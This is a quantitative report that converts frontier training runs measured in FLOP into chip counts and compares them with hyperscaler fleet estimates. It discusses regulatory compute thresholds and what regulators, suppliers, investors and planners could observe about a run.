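# What share of a hyperscaler's AI chips a frontier training run uses

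## What is being compared, and why the share matters

A developer trains a large AI model by running one calculation across thousands of chips for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, are built for AI calculations and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Most of the world's accelerators belong to hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale. The four largest are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns, regardless of who uses them.

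Whether a training run could go unnoticed depends first on the share of the company's chip fleet it uses, and then on how well anyone knows the sizes of the run and the fleet. A run that takes a third of the fleet pushes other work aside. Cloud customers wait, or product teams lose chips they had counted on, and somebody asks why. If a company owns about a million chips, a run that takes a thousandth of them uses only 1,000. An outsider who knows the fleet's size to within ten percent could be off by 100,000 chips in either direction, so comparing totals would not reveal the run.

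### Work, speed and the H100-equivalent

The size of a training run is the amount of arithmetic in it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two abbreviations are often confused. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that trades precision for speed. Running continuously at that peak, a single H100 would need about 160 years to complete 10^25 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of the peak, so they need more chip time.

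Fleets contain chips of many kinds and ages, which a plain count would treat as equal. The research institute Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's accelerators, converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Its *AI Chip Owners* defines this as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the conversion uses their 16-bit speed. The unit measures only peak speed, so two fleets with equal H100e may still differ in how fast they train a given model.

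### Training is one use among several

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Developers also use computing power for experiments that never lead to a product, for generating artificial training data and for running their own models in-house. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumed that training models for release would take 40% of AI computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. This split came from an earlier forecast, and nobody has measured it across the industry.

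A "run" here means the final computation that produces a model, excluding earlier trial runs. Developers usually continue to train a model after the main phase, called pre-training, and counts differ in how they treat this later training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. European regulators similarly add the computation from a provider's later work on a model to that model's total.

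### Owners and users

AI developers often train on chips that another company owns. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips. So a large run on Amazon's chips may well be Anthropic's, but it still counts as a use of Amazon's fleet.

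A laboratory inside a hyperscaler also cannot use all of its parent's chips. Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Across the hyperscalers, Epoch AI distinguishes cloud rental, internal laboratories, and AI inside products such as search and advertising, and finds it "quite unclear" which of these takes the most. Outsiders don't know the size of the other uses, which is a serious gap because a training run competes with them for chips.

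Hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from other companies. Meta has signed contracts for computing power from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers. A Meta training run could therefore use some of Google's chips, and dividing the whole run by Meta's own fleet would then overstate the share of Meta's chips it used.

### Two definitions of the share

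*Chip share* is the number of chips a run occupies at one time, divided by the number of chips in the fleet. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. *Chip-hour share* is the number of chip-hours the run uses, divided by the number available from the fleet in a year.

An invented company owns 100,000 identical chips and sets 20,000 of them to a training run that lasts 73 days.

- Chip share: 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%.
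- Chip-hours of the run: 20,000 × 73 × 24 = 35 million.
- Chip-hours of the fleet in a year: 100,000 × 365 × 24 = 876 million.
- Chip-hour share: 35 / 876 = 4%.

For a fleet of constant size there is a shortcut:

chip-hour share = chip share × (days of the run / 365)

If the company had used 10,000 chips for 146 days, the chip share would have halved to 10% and the chip-hour share would have stayed at 4%. The amount of arithmetic in a run and the efficiency of the chips determine the chip-hours, but the developer chooses how to spread them over time. Chip share is therefore better for judging whether a run crowds out other work while it lasts, and chip-hour share is better for judging how much it contributes to a year's costs. If the fleet mixes several kinds of chip, both shares should be calculated in H100e. If the fleet grows during the year, the denominator is the sum of each month's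 chip-hours, and the shortcut is only approximate.

Forecasters use another ratio that is easy to confuse with these. The "largest model share" in Kumar and Manning is the computing power used for the biggest training run of a year, divided by the total used to train all known models released that year. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva 15% in 2022. The total leaves out inference, experiments and idle chips, so this ratio is a poor guide to how much of a fleet a run used.

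### Why 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

Each of the three sizes is a threshold in a law or in a proposed international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four proposed agreements, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table lists them alongside the thresholds in the laws.

| Law or proposal | Total training FLOP | What applies above the line | Status, December 2026 |
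|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, safety duties | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety documents, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban (monitoring from 10^22) | Proposal |
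| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban (licensing from 10^25) | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban (licensing from 10^25) | Proposal |

Miotti and colleagues would also cap the speed of a computing cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster running at Aguirre's cap would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The European rule is the most exact about reporting. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and classes such a model as having systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the deadline can fall before training begins. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations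 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call on them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. A provider should notify the Commission at that point if its estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep tracking the total throughout development.

The notice should give the FLOP figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The Commission cannot learn from either item how large the fleet that supplied the run's chips was. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must also keep technical documentation, including the computing resources and energy used for the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public learns less. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but it may protect trade secrets when it does.

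The Commission has been able to enforce all this only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

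Two features of the Act limit what it can reveal about a training run. First, it relies on providers to report their models. The Commission can classify an unreported model on its own initiative and fine the provider, but only after it has found out about the model. Second, the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market, such as when a model is essential to a service for others, but a developer may never notify it of a model trained and kept purely for research.

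In the United States the threshold has been 10^26. The federal AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used it to define "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, which left the threshold to state law. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above the threshold to publish a transparency report when they deploy one, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in the version agreed by the governor and legislature, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The California law does not require notice before a training run begins, so a run could end months before the developer had to report anything about the new release.

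The compute thresholds have stayed fixed while training runs have grown. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26, and they expected between 103 and 306 above the lower threshold by the end of 2028. A run of 10^25 FLOP is now fairly ordinary, but it still triggers legal duties in Europe. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Two of the proposed agreements would impose a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on everyone.

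### Four observers

"Unnoticed" needs an observer, and four of them have very different information.

The company's own *planners* decide which team or customer gets which chips, so they can hardly be unaware of a large run. European legislators assumed that they know about it beforehand; the Act's preamble mentions "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A run can still go unnoticed in the sense that it fits into capacity the company would have bought and kept available anyway, so that it needs no extra order and no team has to give anything up. When a tenant does the training, the landlord's planners know how many chips they have rented out and for how long, but perhaps not for what purpose.

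*Suppliers*, such as Nvidia or Google's chip partner Broadcom, know what they have shipped. But they sometimes sell first to a company that assembles servers, and according to Epoch AI, weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and their first use in a data center. An order for 50,000 accelerators also looks the same whether the buyer plans to train a model or serve a chatbot. A supplier won't notice a training run if the customer would have placed the same orders without it.

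*Investors* read published accounts, which show capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers) in totals that cover every use. Accountants judge whether an item is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to investors. A training run can cost a great deal and still not be material for a company of this size, in which case the accounts won't list it separately.

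A *government or outside researcher* is in the weakest position unless the law requires someone to tell them. A regulator with a valid notice on file knows the size of the run to two digits. Without a notice, it relies on much the same estimates as a researcher, plus whatever its inspectors or intelligence services can add. Those estimates are better for identifying who owns chips than what the chips are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to an owner. But an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a hyperscaler owned would still have to estimate how much of the fleet was used for training, and would miss any run smaller than the error in that estimate.

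## Convert the run's FLOP into chips and weeks

A chip's useful output during a training run is its peak speed, multiplied by its utilization (the fraction of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic) and by the number of seconds it works. Dividing the run's total FLOP by the output of one chip gives the number of chips:

chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds)

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, it achieves about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 chips. For a run of that length, the number of chips is proportional to the FLOP.

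| Size of run | H100s for 90 days, 16-bit | H100s for 90 days, 8-bit, same utilization | H100-hours, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 1,625 | 7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 16,250 | 70 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 162,500 | 700 million |

These counts are also in H100e. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 14,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each equivalent to 2.3 H100e, if they reached the same utilization.

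When a developer doesn't publish the total FLOP, outsiders usually estimate it from the model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models, called "mixtures of experts", use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. The rule describes pretraining and leaves out some smaller terms, but it is accurate enough for comparison with thresholds a factor of ten apart.

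### A test on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published nearly everything the formula needs, though the model dates from July 2024 and is old by the field's standards. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports the same total, a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, and 41% utilization in the main configuration.

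The formula then gives a duration of 3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41) = 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. That is 26 million chip-hours. Meta's published description of the model lists 30.8 million, so the formula's estimate is 16% too low.

Most of the gap comes from lost time. Meta measured utilization while the run was working, and reported only that the run made progress more than 90% of the time. Dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate to 29 million chip-hours, 6% below the real figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from later training or periods on a smaller cluster. Utilization averaged 35% over all the chip-hours Meta recorded, which makes 35% a better figure than the paper's 41% for calculating calendar days.

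### Duration

The developer can choose the duration more freely than any other input to the formula. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 48,800 H100s to finish in 60 days or 16,300 to finish in 180 days, and uses 70 million chip-hours either way.

Competition limits how long a run can last. A developer who starts later can use faster chips and better methods, and eventually overtakes one who started early. *The Longest Training Run* (2022), by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, concluded from this that runs are unlikely to last more than 14 or 15 months. Published runs have been much shorter. Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 78 days if all 16,384 chips had worked on it throughout. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took less than two months to pretrain its V3 model.

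A shorter run needs more chips working at once, so each training step processes a larger batch of text, and beyond a certain size a larger batch improves the model very little. The chips also spend more time exchanging results. Meta got 43% utilization from 8,192 chips and 41% from 16,384 in otherwise similar configurations. Because of this small loss, halving the duration takes slightly more than twice the chips.

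### Precision

An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but training in 8 bits still takes more than half as many chips because only part of the work speeds up. The large matrix multiplications can run in 8 bits, while developers keep other steps at higher precision to protect the model's quality. Moving data between chips may also take as long as before.

If the matrix multiplications take 70% of the time and become twice as fast, and the other 30% is unchanged, the run takes 0.30 + 0.35 = 65% of its former time. The chip count for 10^26 FLOP then falls from 32,500 to about 21,000 instead of halving to 16,250. Utilization drops from 40% to 31% when measured against the 8-bit peak, though each chip does more useful work than before.

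DeepSeek is the best documented case. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers did most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits and kept attention and some other calculations at higher precision. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1's chips reached about 4 × 10^14 in 16 bits.

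When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in 2025, it similarly said it was training the largest, Behemoth, in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs, each doing 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If those were H100s, each was running at 20% of its 8-bit peak.

So in these three large runs, an H100-class chip did between 3.4 and 4.0 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, whatever the number format. That makes the 16-bit column of the table a safer default than the 8-bit column, even for a developer known to train in 8 bits. Training in 8 bits may still be faster for a given model. V3 and Behemoth are mixtures of experts, which need more communication between chips, and they might have been even slower in 16 bits.

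Newer chips complicate the conversion to H100e. Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, according to Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. On older chips the ratio is two. H100e ratings are based on 8-bit speed, so a Rubin chip used for 16-bit training does less than half as much work as older chips with the same rating. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy about 71,000 H100e of Rubin chips instead of 32,500.

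Precision also causes confusion about FLOP totals. An 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one operation, so a total based on parameters and tokens is the same in either format. But a total based on a cluster's size and running time also relies on an assumed peak speed, which depends on the format, so assuming the wrong format doubles or halves the total.

### Utilization and lost time

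Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from their own memory, for results from other chips, and for the slowest chip in the group to finish. Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1. The lowest figure came from training on very long texts, which Meta had to split across chips. The largest developers seldom publish utilization for their newest models, so the 30% to 50% range used here, measured against the 16-bit peak, is a judgment based on older and more open runs. At that utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days needs between 26,000 and 43,300 H100s.

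Failures also take up some of the run's time. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions of the Llama 3.1 run. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and hardware caused most of them. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time, so it lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average.

At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 325,000 H100s would suffer an unexpected interruption about every nine minutes. If each interruption still lost 17 minutes, the run would make no progress. A developer at that scale has to replace failed machines while the others keep running, or lose much less time at each restart. Some time will still be lost. If failures take up 5% of the time, the number of chips needed for 10^26 FLOP rises from 32,500 to 34,200, and at 20% it rises to 40,600.

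### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the chips can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model first has to generate the text it trains on, by making many attempts at a task such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

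Writing the attempts is inference, which uses a chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently. The model produces each attempt one token at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters from memory again for every token. Even when the chips process many attempts together, memory speed often limits how fast they can work. Long attempts also delay the rest, and in some tasks the chips sit idle while ordinary processors run the model's code.

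An example with assumed utilizations shows the size of the effect. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six, so writing is a quarter of the arithmetic. Suppose the chips reach 5% utilization while writing and 35% while learning. The average has to go by time:

average utilization = 1 / (0.25/0.05 + 0.75/0.35) = 14%

At that rate, each FLOP of RL takes nearly three times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining at 40% utilization. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100s if it is all pretraining, 44,600 if RL makes up a fifth of the FLOP, and 62,700 if RL makes up half.

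A few years ago the correction was negligible. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and at that ratio RL at 14% utilization adds only 2% to the chip count. Around September 2024 researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning models", which made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace it would catch up with pretraining in eight months, after which it could grow only as fast as total training compute. Each developer's current ratio is one of the larger unknowns in the conversion.

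RL also affects which chips a developer uses. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that new chips are attractive for RL, even while there are too few of them to serve a large model to all its users, because slow generation on old hardware reduces the number of training steps that fit into a few months. If so, counting physical chips would understate the RL phase. Counting in H100e is fairer, but H100e is based on arithmetic speed, and generation depends more on memory.

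### How far the choices move the answer

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, with the other settings left at 16 bits, 40% utilization and 90 days:

| Choice | Range | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 180 to 60 days | 16,300 to 48,800 |
| Precision | 8-bit at full gain to 16-bit | 16,300 to 32,500 |
| Utilization | 50% to 30% | 26,000 to 43,300 |
| Lost time | 5% to 20% | 34,200 to 40,600 |
| RL, at 14% utilization | none to half of the FLOP | 32,500 to 62,700 |

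The run needs about 7,000 H100s if every choice is at its low end and nearly 130,000 if every choice is at its high end. Neither extreme is likely, since all five choices would have to be off in the same direction. If the five errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of squares on a logarithmic scale gives an error of slightly more than a factor of two in either direction. The error in chip-hours is a factor of about 1.7, because it excludes the uncertainty in duration.

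An outsider who knows only that a run used 10^26 FLOP can therefore estimate that it ran on roughly 15,000 to 70,000 H100s. Knowing the dates and the type of chip narrows this range considerably. The developer's engineers can forecast the number of chips much more closely because they have measured utilization on smaller runs.

### How large runs are now

The largest training runs have grown, but the best models have not always been the largest. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models used less than roughly 6 × 10^25.

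Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it had no exact figures for either. OpenAI had found that more post-training on a smaller model gave better results than further pretraining. Under pressure from competitors, it had neither the time nor the spare chips to do the same on a model the size of GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A company's research can therefore use more chips even in a year when its flagship run shrinks.

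### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. AI companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged a downside to publishing this one, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

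The statement is best credited to McCandlish, whose post Nesov links to when quoting it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* instead credits Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The confusion is understandable, because Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text), came out the same day as McCandlish's post. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the number to McCandlish's post and the explanation to Kaplan's article.

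Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. According to 机器之心's summary of the article, a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Computing power would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

The total includes post-training and RL, according to a second post on X that backslashN links to. It is less clear how to count synthetic data. A year earlier, Epoch AI had asked whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that wrote training data for it. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. A model made this way can have a total well under 10^26 FLOP even if the larger model it depends on does not.

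The word "most" would also allow all of Anthropic's biggest models to be above the 10^26 FLOP line, because the company releases small models too, and those could make up the majority. Nesov thinks the statement is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models being above the line, and probably Opus 5.5, with Opus 4.5 to 4.8 likely below. Anthropic has not published a list of which models are above it. A 10^26 FLOP training run would have needed 32,500 H100s for 90 days at the standard settings, or about 13,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, each of which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

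The disclosure also showed that at least one well-informed outside estimate was too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained Opus 4.x with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8 bits, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, and the rule for total FLOP reproduces his figure: 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)^2 = 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure, Nesov changed his estimate to 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens per parameter, 16-bit training and 25,000 H100s. That comes to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his first guess. The revised run uses half as many chips, each at half the speed because training is in 16 bits, so at 40% utilization both versions take about 12 weeks.

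### Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Estimates for the largest models of 2026 reach 10^27 FLOP, but the evidence for them is thinner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* called Mythos one of the first models plausibly big enough to make use of 10^27 FLOP. At 120 tokens per parameter, that much compute calls for 1.2 trillion active parameters, which the commenter thought realistic for a model with at least 5 to 10 trillion total parameters. This argument concerns how much compute a model of that size could make use of, so it doesn't establish how much Anthropic used.

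In a more recent reply to backslashN, Nesov worked through a case with a lower figure, in which Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16 bits. Nesov also put Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now due in January 2027, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The forum figures for Mythos and Fable therefore span a factor of about three, and Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out the lowest or the highest.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra starts from a number of chips. In September 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra*). Nvidia knows how many chips it delivers, but it has a commercial interest in large numbers. Huang's figure also does not show how long the chips worked or whether all of them worked on the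 final run.

Press reports have given a figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for the same model, and the formula can check whether that is consistent with Huang's number. A Grace Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16 bits. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them do 10^20 useful FLOP/s, which makes 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 10^27 in 116. So the figures agree if the whole cluster trained for three to four months. But 30 days at 30% utilization would give only 2 × 10^26, and 90 days of 8-bit training, if it ran twice as fast, would give 1.6 × 10^27. Huang's number is compatible with anything in that range, and the press figure may be an estimate that someone derived from the chips.

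The table converts these sizes into chips at the standard settings of 16 bits, 40% utilization and 90 days.

| Model | Total FLOP | Basis | H100s | Grace Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published by Meta | 12,400 | 4,900 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Stated by McCandlish | Under 32,500 | Under 13,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption | 97,500 | 39,000 |
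| Claude Mythos | Up to 10^27 | Forum comment on model size | Up to 325,000 | Up to 130,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | Press figure, compatible with Huang's chip count | Nearly 325,000 | Nearly 130,000 |

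## Estimate how many chips each company has

Hyperscalers rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so outsiders start with the revenue that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD report every quarter. They divide it by an approximate price per chip to estimate how many chips were sold, then try to work out how many went to each buyer. Epoch AI does this for the whole industry, and the table gives its figures for the four fleets at the end of 2025.

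| Company | Fleet, million H100e | 90% range, million H100e | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.25 to 5.85 | Its own TPUs (75%), Nvidia (25%) |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | Roughly 2.8 to 4.3 | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | 2.5 | Roughly 2.0 to 3.1 | Nvidia, its own Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.87 to 2.84 | Nvidia (80%), AMD (20%) |

The ranges for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The ranges for Microsoft and Amazon are rougher and assume the same relative error as Meta's, about a fifth in either direction.

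Together the four companies owned about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Google held a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding Oracle, the fifth-largest American hyperscaler, brings the group's share to 71%.

These are the newest final figures. When Epoch AI calculated the 71%, it left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final. Its documentation from September 2026 still starts from the fleets at the end of 2025. All four fleets have grown considerably since then.

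### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware separately from its revenue from networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data splits each quarter's computing revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an average price:

chips sold = computing revenue × the model's share of revenue / average price

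In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion, about 3% of which came from software and cloud services. Epoch AI attributes roughly 80% of the hardware revenue to Hopper chips (the H100 and the higher-memory H200). Dividing that share by an average price of $28,000 gives 2.8 million Hoppers. Epoch AI's full model gives 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

The price is the least reliable input. Prices for a single H100 in press and analyst reports range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server's cost. For 2024, Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000.

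Figures from Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. In late 2025, he said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China through October. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Since a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e, Huang's figures come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million, or 7% less. The real gap is smaller if Huang's total included many of the weaker Blackwell chips.

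Google's TPUs take a longer calculation. Google designs them, and Broadcom turns the designs into finished chips and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and custom accelerators made up about 65% of it, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

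price = production cost / (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Broadcom's margin is around 60%, so Google pays about $12,000 for it. The older TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100, so the number of chips that $12 billion buys depends heavily on the mix of generations. Google publishes little about the mix, and Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts. It estimates roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025.

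In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and the mix of TPU generations. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%, because more of them belonged to the faster generations. An outsider can therefore estimate the number of chips almost correctly and still be far off in H100e.

Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Each does 66% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal 0.92 million H100e. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million chips from satellite images and company statements about Project Rainier, the data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, more than a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates for Amazon's whole fleet. As of February, Epoch AI's model still left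 out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

### From chips to owners

Through 2025, all TPUs belonged to Google and, as far as anyone has reported, all Trainium chips belonged to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to attribute to owners because Nvidia does not disclose each buyer's share of its sales. It often sells to server makers, so it has to use purchase orders and product specifications to estimate who the final customers are.

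Nvidia does publish a combined figure for its largest customers. In most quarters of 2025, it attributed about half of its data-center revenue to large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over half to those four and Meta combined. The shares of individual companies have to add up to these totals.

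Financial analysts estimate each company's share of Nvidia's sales. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Microsoft's share of data-center revenue is higher, at about 21%, because the total includes products such as gaming chips, which hyperscalers have little use for. Chip counts for 2024 from Omdia, a market research firm, give Microsoft a share of about 18%.

Few analysts' figures for 2025 are public, so Epoch AI adjusted the earlier ones. It kept Microsoft at 21%, put Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and raised Meta from 11% to about 13%. It raised Meta's figure because, at a constant 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, which is implausible in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI.

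Large buyers also pay less, so a dollar of their spending buys more chips. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then their number of chips per dollar, compared with the market average, is:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

These steps give a rough estimate of Microsoft's fleet. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e. Microsoft's 21% share is 2.7 million, and the discount raises this to about 2.9 million. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought three AMD chips in 2024 for every five that Meta bought. If that ratio still held in 2025, AMD chips add another 0.3 million. The total of 3.2 million is somewhat below Epoch AI's figure of just under 3.5 million. Part of the gap may come from the weaker chips that Nvidia makes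 for China. Nvidia's revenue includes these chips, but Microsoft doesn't buy them, so Microsoft's share of the remaining chips is probably higher than 21%.

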